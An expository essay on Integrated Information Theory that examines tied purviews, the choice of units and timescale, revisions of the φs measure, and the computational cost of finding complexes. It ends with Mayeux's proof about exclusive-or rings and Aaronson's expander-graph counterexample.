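A simple example of a tie is an AND gate wired to an OR gate, with each gate also receiving its own output. Both gates are off. An AND gate turns on only if both inputs are on, so when it is off, the pair has three equally likely past states. The past states of the AND gate, the OR gate, and both together tie at 1/6 as the AND gate's cause. In an illustration that compares this one mechanism with a structure that has no mechanisms, using both gates as cause and effect gives a Φ of 5/36, while using only the AND gate gives half that, 5/72.

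Across all the mechanisms and cuts, Hanson and Walker found 83 valid values of Φ for this two-gate system. For a three-unit part of a model of the fission yeast cell cycle, they found 244 values between 0.00 and 0.83, compared with a published value of 0.09. Of the ten systems they tested, only one, a pair of units that copy each other, had a unique value. Three allowed both zero and positive values, so the theory didn't settle whether they were integrated at all. (One of the three was the AND–OR system, for which Hanson and Walker used PyPhi's output because nobody had published a value.)

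The totals of 83 and 244 may be too high because the modified program can use different causes and effects for the uncut system from one cut to the next, although they should stay the same throughout. The finding about zero still holds. If a cut makes no difference under one choice of causes and effects, Φ is zero for that choice, whatever difference the other cuts make. PyPhi's own positive values come from using one choice throughout.

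### Four attempted repairs

Oizumi and colleagues chose the largest tied purview, because it specifies more of the system for the same amount of integrated information. But tied purviews can be the same size. Tononi had accepted this in a 2012 footnote, quoted by Moon, where he wrote that only one of them is realised "although which one is indeterminate." Hanson and Walker show that three interconnected majority gates, each with three inputs, still have many possible values of Φ under Oizumi and colleagues' rule.

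Krohn and Ostwald prefer the smallest purview, arguing that causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity. In their example, this rule eliminates the pair of inputs but leaves the two single inputs tied. They suggest choosing the input that contributes to more of the network's other, untied causes, but accept that this won't always break the tie.

They also proposed a new definition of Φ, which adds up the integrated information of all the mechanisms and subtracts what remains after the minimum cut. The formula counts each mechanism only once, although Hanson and Walker describe it as adding up the tied values. It gives a unique number because it ignores the probabilities that differ between tied purviews. In the 2014 theory, those probabilities determine what an experience is like, so the new definition leaves that undetermined even though it fixes the quantity of consciousness. According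 to Hanson and Walker, the new measure also gives zero for some systems that seem clearly integrated, including the AND–OR system.

Moon excludes all the tied purviews and takes the next best one that is unique, much as the 2023 version does with whole systems. If two purviews each suffice to account for a mechanism's state, removing either makes no difference, so Moon concludes that neither exists for the system. This argument seems too strong. If two stones hit a window at once, each hard enough to break it, removing either would leave the window broken, but it doesn't follow that neither stone was a cause.

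Hanson and Walker object that Moon's rule gives the AND–OR system a Φ of zero. Their summary of the rule omits the step of taking the next best purview, but Φ is still zero when that step is included. For each gate on its own, all three possible causes tie, so no next best purview remains. The two gates together have no integrated cause, because the OR gate being off is enough to determine the system's past state.

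### Does the problem grow with size?

Hanson and Walker argue that larger systems have more ties. For a system with n states, they count n! purviews and at most n² probability distributions. Each value of integrated information comes from comparing two distributions, so they conclude that there are at most n⁴ different values. Because n! grows faster than n⁴, large enough systems would have far more purviews than values, and many purviews would have to tie.

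Both counts are wrong. There are nⁿ ways, not n², to assign each of n equal portions of probability to one of n states. Many of these assignments produce the same distribution because the portions are interchangeable, but with three or more states there are still more than n² distinct distributions. Purviews are nonempty subsets of units, so a system of m units has 2^m − 1 of them, as Hanson and Walker's own appendix implies.

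Three two-state units, for example, have eight states and only seven purviews. Under the argument, there are at most 64 distributions, but there are actually 6,435. With the correct counts, purviews need not tie. The assumption that probabilities come in multiples of 1/n also fails in the paper's own AND–OR example, which has four states and probabilities of 1/3.

So the argument doesn't show that the problem gets worse with size, although large systems could still have many ties for other reasons. Hanson and Walker suspect that symmetry contributes to ties, which would make idealised networks of identical gates unusually prone to them. Moon suggests that noise might break ties in real systems. Nobody has shown how common ties would be in a brain.

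### What the 2023 version settles

In the current version, tied purviews can no longer change the boundary, because the theory selects the complex by φs before it assigns causes and effects to the mechanisms inside. Hanson and Walker's results concern the 2014 version, so they don't show that the current version's boundaries are ambiguous.

The current rules deal with each kind of tie as follows:

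| What ties | Rule | Effect of any remaining tie on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping candidates | Exclude them and take the next best unique candidate | None, because the search continues |
| A candidate's cause or effect states | Choose the state that gives the highest φs | None, because φs is the same |
| Minimum partitions | Choose the one with the largest undivided loss | None, because φs is the same |
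| A mechanism's purviews | Choose the one that gives the highest Φ | None, because the complex is already fixed |

Ties may still leave the experience of a complex unsettled. If several of its cause or effect states give the same φs, Albantakis and colleagues choose the one with the highest Φ. They say that any remaining ties in highly symmetrical systems "in general" produce structures that are identical from the inside and differ only to an outside observer. They don't prove this for every system. If two tied structures had the same Φ but different arrangements of causes and effects, the complex would have a definite boundary, but the theory would not determine what its experience was like.

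## How the choice of units, timescale and measure moves the boundary

Every network so far had its units, their states and its time step specified in advance, but real matter can be described with different choices of each. Each description has its own transition probabilities and therefore its own φs scores, so the exclusion postulate can't select a system until something determines which description is right.

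Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, describe a network in which this choice moves the boundary. It has four units, A to D, all off. A turns on at the next step with a probability of 0.05, which rises by 0.01 if A itself is on, by 0.1 if B is on, and by 0.8 if C and D are both on. The other units follow the same pattern, so each pair can switch on the other pair, but neither unit in a pair can do this alone.

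When the four units are considered individually, {A,B} and {C,D} each have a φs of 0.044 and the whole network has 0.020, so the pairs are two separate complexes. Suppose instead that A and B form a single unit, α, which is on only when both are on, and that C and D form a matching unit, β. The system {α,β} has a φs of 1.004. Neither pair is a complex any longer, and if no other description has a higher φs, the boundary encloses all four units.

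In IIT, the candidate system with the highest φs across all grains determines the units, their states, the time step and the boundary together.

### What can count as a unit

Marshall and colleagues start from micro units, the finest units that anyone can observe and manipulate. A macro unit groups several micro units, several time steps, or both. It also needs a mapping, a rule for which states of its constituents count as "on" and which as "off". Two constituents have 14 possible mappings over one time step and 65,534 over two.

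With so much freedom, it would be easy to gerrymander a high score, so macro units have to meet four conditions:

- A macro unit has exactly two states. With more, it could conceal detailed workings that no cut between units would ever test.
- Two macro units in a system can't share constituents. They also can't share the background units that carry their effects over several time steps, since this would count the same causal power twice.
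- The constituents must form an integrated system, with a φs above zero.
- The constituents must be "maximally irreducible within", which means that together they score higher than any system someone could build from only some of them.

A second four-unit network shows what the last condition does. Each unit scores 0.024 alone. If A and B have no connection, the pair scores zero and can't be a macro unit. A very weak connection raises the pair's score to 0.005, which is still below A's own score, so the pair remains ineligible. The pair becomes eligible only if the connection is strong. Without this condition, a theorist could assemble a unit, and then a conscious system, from parts that hardly interact.

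A macro unit doesn't need to have higher integrated information than the larger sets that contain it. If it did, no macro unit could be a unit of a larger complex.

The condition is still demanding, since a neuron counts as a unit only if no smaller system inside it has more integrated information than its constituents taken together. Those constituents can themselves be macro units, which makes the condition easier to meet, but whether the neuron qualifies depends on physics far below the scale of neurons. Discovering a finer level of parts would add new candidates and could disqualify old ones.

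The time step matters in the same way. In an eight-unit network made of two similar halves, no set of micro units scores above 0.135. If each half becomes one macro unit, whose state depends on a single constituent over two time steps, the pair scores 1.118. For a single micro unit, however, longer steps only compound the noise. Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the brain's units are minicolumns (narrow columns of cortical neurons), the time step might be about 30 milliseconds. A change in the timing of individual spikes would then affect experience only if it switched a minicolumn from one of its two states to the other.

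### Two noisy AND gates

The smallest system that scores higher under a coarser description has two units, A and B, both off. Each is an imperfect AND gate that turns on with probability 0.95 if both units are on, 0.06 if only the other unit is on, and 0.05 otherwise.

The pair scores 0.005 when treated as two units. While A is off, B's state changes A's chance of turning on only from 0.05 to 0.06, so cutting the connection has almost no effect.

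Now let α be a single unit that is on only when A and B are both on. If α is on, it stays on with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If α is off, A and B could be in any of three states. Marshall and colleagues give these equal weight, which makes the chance that both turn on about 0.003, so α stays off with a probability of 0.997. The chance level for "off" is the average of 0.997 and 0.097, or 0.547. The probability that α was off before, given that it is off now, is 0.997/(0.997 + 0.097) = 0.911. The cause information is therefore

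0.911 × log₂(0.997/0.547) = 0.79

The effect information is slightly higher, so φs is 0.79, more than 150 times the score of the two-unit description.

The complex consists of the same matter under both descriptions, but it has one unit under the coarser one and two under the finer one. In IIT, this changes what the experience is like.

### A penalty for predictability

In October 2025, Mayner and colleagues proposed a revision of φs that reverses this result. They argue that a system can't make a difference to itself unless it has alternatives. Their example is a single unit that copies its own state perfectly. An experimenter can switch it on and off and see that it copies, but if it is on and left alone, it will always stay on.

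They therefore add a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, which measures how open the alternatives are. In the notation used earlier for effect and cause states, it is

effect differentiation = −log₂ P(ê | s)

cause differentiation = −log₂ R(ĉ | s)

Both are zero when the outcome is certain and grow as it becomes less certain. Intrinsic information is now called "intrinsic specification", and the revised φs is the smallest of the integration loss, the differentiation and the specification. Under this revision, a single unit that keeps its state with probability p scores zero when p is 1, because no other outcome is possible, and when p is 0.5, because both states are equally likely. Its score peaks at 0.427 when p is 0.744.

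In the AND example, α is 99.7% certain to stay off, so its effect differentiation is only −log₂ 0.997, or about 0.004. This caps its φs at 0.004. The finer, two-unit description still has a φs of 0.005, so the exclusion postulate now selects it.

Which description wins depends on the noise. Mayner and colleagues vary the 0.05 in the example and change the 0.95 to match. They report that the finer description wins below 0.096 and the coarser one above it. (Their formulas seem to put the switch nearer 0.06. At 0.08, for instance, they give about 0.010 for α and 0.005 for the pair. The result at 0.05 is the same either way.)

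Applying the revised formula to other networks gives mixed results:

| Network | φs in 2023 | Revised φs | Effect on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units that copy each other perfectly | 2 | 0 | The pair is no longer a complex |
| Eight units with three complexes | F 0.49, ring 0.12, {G,H} 0.06 | F 0.18, the others unchanged | None |
| Two noisy AND gates | α 0.79, pair 0.005 | α 0.004, pair 0.005 | Same matter, but two units instead of one |
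| Four units in two pairs | {α,β} 1.004, each pair 0.044 | {α,β} 0.02, each pair 0.044 | None, if α and β have a different mapping |

In the last row, the original macro units score lower than the separate pairs. But if α is off only when A and B are both off, and β works the same way, the system {α,β} scores about 0.21. That is higher than either pair, so the boundary still encloses all four units. A six-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues used in 2023 also remains a single complex.

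The reason for the revision is open to question. A perfect copier has plenty of cause–effect power when judged by what would happen if someone set it to different states. But it has no chance of doing otherwise from the state it is actually in. Having that chance is a further requirement, and someone could accept all of the axioms without accepting it.

The revision also makes the source of the noise important. According to Mayner and colleagues, a macro unit can have alternatives even when its constituents are nearly deterministic, because many micro states correspond to one macro state. A critic could reply that this uncertainty comes from leaving out detail, not from anything undecided in the system itself. IIT's proponents would say that the detail doesn't exist from the system's own perspective. But that is true only if the macro description is the right one, which is what the score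 is supposed to determine.

### Descriptions with memory

Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano (2019) doubt that the competition between descriptions has a definite result. In *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, they argue that the calculation fails for any description with memory, where the next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one.

For example, suppose a lamp always stays on for exactly two time steps. Someone who knows only that it is on now can't tell whether it is about to go off, because that depends on whether it was already on a step ago. IIT requires a single probability of "off next, given on now", and there isn't one without an assumption about the lamp's history. Barrett and Mediano point out that brain activity has memory at many levels, from the electrical signals on the scalp to the currents through single membrane channels. They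 say that because IIT takes a maximum over all descriptions, a single description with memory is enough to leave the maximum undefined.

*Intrinsic units* supplies the missing probability. Its procedure sets a macro unit to a state by putting the unit's constituents through every sequence of micro states that counts as that state, with equal weight. If the lamp's "on" covers two micro states, "first step" and "second step", the probability of "off next" is one half. So if the finest units have finitely many states and no memory of their own, every permitted coarser description has a definite φs. Marshall and colleagues don't present this as a reply to Barrett and Mediano, but it seems to answer much of their objection.

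Barrett and colleagues renewed the objection in 2026 without discussing this step. They reject another repair, Kleiner and Tull's 2021 suggestion to use a system's entire future instead of only its next state. The calculation still has to treat some parts of the system as unknown, and for a part with memory, a distribution over its present states isn't enough to determine what it does next.

Barrett and Mediano give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at random at each step, described only by whether it is above some threshold. The chance that it stays above depends on how far above it is now, and because the number can be arbitrarily large, its possible values can't all be given equal weight. This difficulty comes more from the infinite range than from memory. If the number could only run from 1 to 100 and the threshold were 50, equal weighting would give a 99% chance of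 staying above it.

Equal weighting is also debatable because some of the sequences it includes may never occur naturally. Albantakis and colleagues defend it by arguing that observed frequencies belong to an outside observer's perspective. But the weights depend on the number of micro states, so the scores could change if physicists found that one micro state was really two.

### Continuous quantities and fields

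Many ordinary physical quantities have no uniform distribution. A neuron's membrane potential, for example, varies continuously and has no exact upper or lower limit, so its possible values can't all be equally likely. Setting limits wouldn't fully solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide which quantity should be spread evenly. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, the median speed is 5 metres per second, but if every kinetic energy over that range of speeds is equally likely, the median speed is about 7.1.

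IIT's proponents avoid this by assuming that time is discrete and every system has finitely many states. Barrett and Mediano reply that the proponents would then have to prove that scores stay below some upper limit as descriptions become finer. The two-state condition limits a single unit's score to one ibit, but dividing matter more finely can add units without end. Even an upper limit wouldn't guarantee that one description scores highest, because scores could keep rising towards the limit without reaching it.

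Barrett and colleagues add that the most successful theories in physics, including general relativity and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields rather than discrete units. Space and time may be discrete at extremely small scales, but fields describe everything physicists can currently observe. Barrett has proposed rewriting IIT so that consciousness depends on the structure of the electromagnetic field. If a formula for this existed, researchers would not need to search through different descriptions, and neurons would matter because they give the field its complex shape.

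*Intrinsic units* contains no direct reply, but it suggests one. Marshall and colleagues hold that the physical world consists entirely of transition probabilities, with no underlying stuff for them to describe. They also say that the theory doesn't require spacetime to be fundamental. On this view, fields are a useful way of summarising what the finest units do. This position is consistent, but it commits IIT to the claim that nature has a finest level made of two-state units, which present physics gives little reason to believe.

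### Do the axioms single out one measure?

Even with the units settled, the boundary depends on the formula, which has changed repeatedly:

| Version | What the measure compares | How it compares them |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | What the current state implies about the past of the whole, and of its parts taken separately | Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages a log ratio of probabilities over all past states |
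| 2014 | The causes and effects of every mechanism, before and after a cut | Earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far |
| 2023 | The probabilities tied to one cause state and one effect state, before and after a cut | Intrinsic difference, a single log ratio multiplied by a single probability |
| 2025 | The same | Intrinsic difference, capped by differentiation and specification |

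One of Barrett and Mediano's objections was that the 2014 version needed a distance between states, and that units with more than two states allow several reasonable distances, with no principled way to choose among them. The 2023 version no longer uses such a distance, so this objection no longer applies.

Albantakis and colleagues say that their new measures satisfy the postulates "uniquely". Mayner and colleagues explain that intrinsic difference is the only measure with a certain list of mathematical properties, and that the postulates motivate that list, which is weaker than showing that they entail it. The formula for φs also includes a way of dividing each loss by the number of connections cut, a rule for ties and a treatment of the background, and other choices might fit the postulates too. The 2025 revision, for example, keeps the same postulates and the same intrinsic difference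 but produces different scores. Barrett and colleagues conclude that, even if someone repairs the algorithm, they will still have to prove that no other algorithm fits the axioms.

The choice of measure can greatly affect the result. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared six measures, five inspired by the 2008 version of IIT and one included for comparison. In one test, they fed random noise to two connected nodes and made the noise at one node increasingly similar to the noise at the other. As the similarity increased, one measure grew without limit, another didn't change, three fell towards zero and the sixth became negative. They also used the measures to rank six eight-node networks. All the measures put the fully connected network last, but a ring with connections in both directions came third on two measures and fifth on two others.

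None of these measures is φs, and Mediano and colleagues didn't use them to draw boundaries. The measures also use a system's observed behaviour, whereas IIT uses equally weighted interventions. This favours IIT in one respect, because two of the six measures come from two ways of writing the 2008 formula that are equivalent under equal weighting but not for observed behaviour. Still, the comparison shows that the idea of a whole exceeding its parts is too loose to determine a formula, so the axioms would have to supply most of the constraints.

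IIT's proponents can reasonably say that a theory may improve its measure as it develops. The changes to φs don't show that there is no correct measure, just as the many revisions to thermometers didn't show that temperature depends on the observer. But physicists could check one thermometer against another and against the melting of ice. If two versions of φs draw different boundaries around the same neurons, it is much less clear what could show which version is right.

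## What can be computed and what can be proved

Even with the units, the timescale and the measure settled, it may be impossible to find the boundary. Critics who say so can mean different things. Some mean that φs is undefined, so there is no right answer, as in Barrett and Mediano's objection about descriptions with memory. Others might mean that φs has a definite value but is uncomputable, so no procedure is guaranteed to find it. The halting problem is a well-known example of uncomputability. Every program either stops eventually or runs forever, but no single method can determine which for every program. A critic might also mean only that φs takes too long to calculate.

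For a finite system with known transition probabilities and a fixed grain, the only objection that applies is that the search takes too much computation. The search does end, because such a system has finitely many candidates, each candidate has finitely many states and cuts, and each score takes a finite amount of arithmetic.

If the transition probabilities are exact fractions, a computer can check whether two scores are equal. If they are known only as decimals, more digits can show that two scores differ but can never confirm that they are equal. This matters in the network of three identical units, where an exact tie and a tiny difference can lead to different complexes. The search over grains ends only if there is a limit on how many time steps a macro unit can span. Even two constituents have about 1.8 × 10^19 possible mappings over three time steps.

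### The size of the search

A system of N units has 2^N − 1 candidates at a fixed grain. The number of permitted cuts grows even faster.

| Units | Candidates | Different ways to cut the largest candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 510,000 |
| 20 | about a million | about 1.4 × 10^18 |
| 302 | about 8 × 10^90 | more than 10^490 |

A computer that checked a billion cuts per second would need about 43 years for the largest candidate in the 20-unit system. The system in the last row has as many units as the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has neurons. The number of possible states is also a problem. Tegmark notes in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) that even 300 two-state units have more possible states than the universe has particles.

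Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) report in *PyPhi* that the software of that name can handle about 10 to 12 units. On a machine with 32 processor cores, it took about 1 second to find the main complex in a ring of three noisy majority gates, 16 seconds for five gates, and 2.75 hours for seven. They say the running time grows roughly as 53^n for n units, while Hanson and Walker count about 13^n steps. Going from three gates to seven multiplied the time by about 10,000, which is closer to the increase expected from 13^n (29,000) than from 53^n (7.9 million). Both figures describe one way of searching and don't rule out a faster one.

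These timings are for the 2014 version of the theory. The 2023 version can select a winner without analysing every mechanism first, but it allows many more cuts. Calculating Φ then requires another search through the winner's subsets. The 2026 paper *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* gives one example with three units and 60 causal relations, and another with five units and more than 13,000.

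Researchers who apply the formulas to brain recordings therefore use very small systems. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* (Onoda, 2026) combines the roughly 78 neurons recorded in each mouse into four elements, each "on" if any of its neurons fired within a short window. Earlier studies typically used four or five elements. PyPhi can find the most integrated set among four elements, but the experimenter has already decided which neurons to include and how to group them, so the calculation can't show where a complex in the mouse's brain begins and ends.

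### Faster searches for simpler measures

The weakest link is much easier to find if the measure of integration is submodular, as some are. A measure is submodular if the gain from adding a given unit to a set never increases as other units join the set, counting a loss as a negative gain. If the measure also treats both sides of a cut alike, Queyranne's algorithm finds the weakest division of N units into two parts after roughly N³ evaluations, without trying every division. Hidaka and Oizumi showed in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) that this works for mutual information, which measures how much the state of one part reveals about the state of the other.

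In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018) tried the algorithm on two measures that are not submodular. They estimated that for one of them, searching a 100-unit system would take 197 seconds, compared with 10^25 seconds for an exhaustive search. They also compared the algorithm's results with exhaustive searches of 14-unit networks. It always found the right cut for one measure, but for the other it failed in 3% of the networks that consisted of two unconnected halves.

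Kitazono and colleagues say that these failures would hardly affect the measured amount of integration, because the errors were small. But they would matter for drawing boundaries. The correct value for two unconnected halves is zero, but the algorithm instead cut off a single unit and returned a value slightly above zero. Under IIT, a candidate with zero integration cannot be a complex, so this error would make the two halves together a possible complex when they should be ruled out.

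The algorithm is also hard to apply to φs. Kitazono and colleagues tested only cuts into two parts, and they note that dividing the loss by a correction for the size of the parts can destroy submodularity. Calculating φs involves such a correction, along with one-way cuts and cuts into many parts. Toker and Sommer report in *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) that the algorithm usually splits one unit from the rest, even when the measure includes a correction meant to prevent this. They instead use a clustering method to pick out a few promising cuts.

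Queyranne's algorithm speeds up only the search for a candidate's weakest link. Kitazono and colleagues say that it can't search for the complex itself. A system of 302 units has about 8 × 10^90 candidates, so even someone who could score each one instantly would still have too many to compare.

### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues object to the common claim that researchers have approximated Φ in real brains. For one quantity to approximate another, they say, both must be well defined and the difference between them must have a known limit. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for a rocket's path because physicists can calculate the largest possible error. A proxy only tends to vary with the thing of interest. Gross domestic product is a proxy for a country's standard of living, rather than an approximation of it, because no formula connects the two.

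By this standard, existing brain measures are proxies for Φ. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which measures the variety in the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Barrett and colleagues argue that nothing could approximate Φ for a brain, because Φ is not well defined there. Even if the equal-weighting procedure in *Intrinsic units* solves that problem, nobody has shown how far the index can differ from Φ.

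The distinction also applies to shortcuts for small networks. PyPhi's "cut one" approximation tries only cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. In the 2014 version of the theory, this can never give a value below the true Φ, because Φ is the smallest loss over all cuts and the shortcut tries fewer of them. But it doesn't limit how far above the true Φ the value can be. For φs, the same shortcut could give a value that is too low. In the earlier ten-unit example, it would miss the division between the two clusters, which loses 1.5 ibits, and could report the 0.9 ibits lost by cutting off one unit.

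Researchers can test a shortcut only where they can also calculate the exact answer. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (2019) compared several shortcuts with exact values for 2,032 random networks, none with more than six units. Close agreement in networks this small is encouraging, but it doesn't show how large the error could be in a network of a thousand units.

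However, one can find a boundary without knowing every exact score, by showing that one candidate scores at least a certain amount and that every overlapping candidate scores less than that amount.

### A ring that beats all its parts

In October 2026, Arnaud Mayeux used this strategy to prove that certain systems of unlimited size are complexes. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, considers a ring of N two-state units. At each step, every unit takes the exclusive-or of its own state and the states of the next two units clockwise, which means that it turns on if an odd number of the three are on. If N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the whole ring has a φs of at least 4 and every smaller set of its units has less than 4. This holds whatever state the ring is in. (The printed theorem says "more than 4" for the ring, but the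 proof gives "at least 4", which is enough.)

The exclusive-or rule makes it easy to calculate how much information a cut destroys. If noise replaces even one of a unit's three inputs, the unit becomes equally likely to turn on or off, whatever the other two inputs are. A cut therefore destroys exactly one ibit for each unit that loses an input, and Mayeux calls such a unit damaged. The calculation for causes gives the same answer because every state of the ring has exactly one possible predecessor. That would not be true if N were divisible by 3, because flipping two out of every three units around the ring would then change exactly two inputs of every unit, and the original and flipped states would lead to the same next state.

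The minimum partition is the cut with the fewest damaged units per possible connection severed. For a ring of eight, the options are:

| Damaged units | Possible connections severed | Damaged units per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | at most 16 | at least 0.125 |
| 3 | at most 26 | at least 0.115 |
| 4, with the ring cut into three arcs | 36 | 0.111 |

The cut in the last row divides the ring into arcs of three, three and two units. It severs every possible connection between the arcs except those running in one direction between the two-unit arc and one neighbouring arc. This cut has a lower ratio than any cut that damages three units or fewer, so the minimum partition must damage at least four units, and φs is at least 4. Mayeux proves the corresponding inequalities for every permitted N.

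The proof for smaller sets depends on a cut that uses a gap in the ring. Suppose that unit 5 is missing and unit 4 is present. The cut severs the inputs that a run of units ending at unit 4 receives from the rest of the set. In the complete ring, this would damage unit 4, which reads units 5 and 6, and unit 3, which reads units 4 and 5. Without unit 5, unit 3 has no input from outside the run, so the cut damages at most unit 4.

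Now choose the run so that it contains half of the set's n units, rounded down. The cut severs at least (n² − 1)/4 possible connections, so its ratio is at most 4/(n² − 1). The minimum partition can't have a higher ratio, and no cut can sever more than n(n − 1) connections. Therefore

φs ≤ n(n − 1) × 4/(n² − 1) = 4n/(n + 1) < 4

For seven of the eight units, the limit is 3.5. The formula doesn't cover single units, but a two-state unit can score at most 1.

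This result avoids one of the earlier problems with φs. Every cut tied for minimum partition in the whole ring causes a loss of at least 4, so the result holds whether the theory selects the largest or smallest loss among tied cuts. It does depend on dividing losses by the number of possible connections. Without that step, the ring's φs would be 1, the loss from severing one unit's inputs, and the proof would no longer separate the ring from its parts.

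The theorem covers a ring of 302 units, the number of neurons in the roundworm, because 302 is not divisible by 3. The ring has 8 × 10^90 candidates, too many to compare one by one, but the proof rules out all except the whole ring.

The proof depends on every unit following the same simple rule, so it doesn't cover the roundworm itself. Mayeux also assumes that the ring is alone, so there are no competing systems that include outside units. He doesn't compare the ring with coarser descriptions of the same units. The theorem uses the 2023 definition of φs. Under the 2025 revision, every fully deterministic system scores zero, so the ring would not be a complex.

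### From a boundary to a lower bound on Φ

Mayeux also proves that the ring's Φ becomes enormous. Earlier work by Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2024), had shown how large Φ could possibly be, but nobody had proved that a growing family of complexes reaches large values. When all the units are on,

Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N)/(2N) − 1

where ⌊N²/8⌋ is N²/8 rounded down. The bound says nothing useful for rings of 11 or fewer, but it exceeds 26 million for 20 units and 10^46 for 40.

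The first step is to show that every run of at least three neighbouring units makes a causal distinction of its own. Each unit belongs to at least N²/8 of these runs. The distinctions made by runs that share a unit have causes and effects that overlap at that unit, so every group of two or more of these distinctions forms a relation. M distinctions have 2^M − 1 − M such groups. Each relation contributes at least 2^(−N)/(2N) to Φ, and summing these contributions gives the bound.

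By contrast, φs stays below 8 however large the ring becomes, because the three-arc cut limits it. If a 40-unit ring were part of a larger network, an overlapping set with a φs of 8 could therefore exclude it, even if that set had a tiny Φ. (What such a high Φ in so simple a system implies about consciousness is a separate question.)

Mayeux verified both theorems in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Mayeux set the strategy and wrote the statements to be proved, and AI language models wrote most of the formal proofs. The definitions of the theory's quantities take up about 7,300 lines, and the proofs of the results about the ring take up about 9,200. Lean's check ensures that the theorems follow from those definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions match IIT.

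The formal work also exposed mistakes. Mayeux had expected Φ to grow much faster, roughly as 2^(2^N), but this would require far more distinctions than the ring has. Exhaustive checks of rings with 8, 10, 11 and 13 units found only N(N − 3) + 1 distinctions, which is 41 for the 8-unit ring. This exact count is the only formal result in the paper that Mayeux did not prove in Lean.

### Can a boundary be real if nobody can find it?

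The difficulty of finding a boundary is a poor reason to doubt that it exists. Queyranne's algorithm reduces an infeasible search to a few minutes without changing the network. If a boundary had to be findable to be real, writing a better program could give a network a boundary it didn't have before.

IIT's proponents also don't claim that the brain carries out this search. As Barrett and colleagues explain, researchers use the algorithm to calculate facts about consciousness, but the theory doesn't treat consciousness itself as a calculation. A set of neurons can have the highest φs without anything comparing it with the alternatives.

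A boundary that nobody can locate can still matter to a theory of what exists, because it would make it true that there is one subject in a certain place and not thousands. Researchers can also use the rule to reach some general conclusions without searching, such as ruling out any set of several units in which one has no influence on the others.

But the rule is much less useful for answering questions about a particular brain. Oizumi and colleagues accepted in 2014 that they could not feasibly apply their full calculation to a brain, partly because nobody can put a brain into all its possible states. They suggested working with partial data, for example by showing people films or stimulating small regions of cortex. Such experiments may reveal which regions interact strongly, but a doctor could not use them to determine whether a patient whose hemispheres are barely connected has one complex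 or two, because that can depend on a tiny difference between scores that nobody can calculate.

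## Verdicts on simple circuits and digital computers

Nobody can search a brain for its complexes, but IIT has fairly clear implications for some simpler systems. Critics find two of these implications absurd. One is that certain circuits made of identical logic gates are conscious, perhaps more so than people. The other is that a digital computer could behave exactly like a conscious being without being conscious.

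### Aaronson's counterexample

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the first complaint in 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He asked whether IIT could identify which physical systems are conscious and agree with common sense wherever common sense has a clear answer. He called this the Pretty-Hard Problem, as distinct from explaining why consciousness exists, and considered IIT a serious but failed attempt to solve it.

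The counterexample is a system of n numbers, each from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. At each step, the system treats its numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n different points, keeping only the remainder after division by p. For example, if the points are 1 and 2, the numbers a and b become a + b and a + 2b. CD and DVD players use this kind of arithmetic to correct errors.

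No cut divides such a system into parts that don't affect each other. Suppose we split eight numbers into two groups of four. If we randomise one group, the new numbers in the other group are equally likely to take any of the p⁴ possible combinations. Each group therefore sends the other 4 log₂ p bits, the most information that four of these numbers can hold.

Aaronson used an older measure, which divides the loss from a cut by the size of the smaller group. All the cuts then tie, and the score could be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p. To get a definite answer, Aaronson made half of the new numbers copies of the other half. This weakens the link between two particular halves, so the cut between them becomes the only minimum, with a loss of (n/2) log₂ p. With 10¹⁴ numbers, which Aaronson thought existing computers could manage, the score would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain.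 Aaronson found it ironic that making the system less integrated had secured its high score. (A rule like the current one, which selects the largest loss among tied cuts, would have made the change unnecessary.)

In this system every number affects every other, whereas a real logic gate has only a few inputs. Aaronson replied that an expander graph can produce a similar effect. In such a network, each gate may have as few as three connections, but any group of gates connects to a noticeably larger group, so every cut severs many connections. The gates can all be exclusive-or gates. The output can become the next input, which answers the objection that signals only run forwards.

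Aaronson calculated the score of the whole system but not the scores of its parts, so he did not rule out that one of the parts might score higher and exclude the whole. In a similar system, Mayeux's ring of exclusive-or gates, the whole ring scores higher than any of its parts, and its Φ can exceed 10⁴⁶ with only 40 gates. The 2025 revision of φs would give a perfectly reliable circuit a score of zero, but this does little to rule out real circuits, because real gates sometimes fail and a noisy circuit can have a positive score.

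### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, saying in a 14-page response that even a flat grid of exclusive-or gates, each connected to its neighbours, could be conscious if it were large enough. Aaronson quotes and answers this response in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. He estimated that the grid's score would grow with the square root of the number of gates, while a single row of gates would have a low score however long it was.

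Tononi also suggested that the grid might experience empty space. When we look at a blank wall, we are immediately aware of many locations, some close together and some to the left of others. According to IIT, something in the brain must have causal relations that match these spatial relations. A grid has causal relations of the right form whether its gates are on or off.

Aaronson objected that an experience of a wall is not an experience had by a wall. This objection seems to miss Tononi's argument, which is about the parts of the brain that produce spatial experience. Barrett and colleagues explain that the connected groups of units in a grid overlap in the same pattern as the spots we can pick out in our visual field. Still, grid-like areas of cortex could explain why our experience is spatial without other grids having spatial experiences, just as a lens helps to explain why a photograph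 looks the way it does but can't take photographs on its own.

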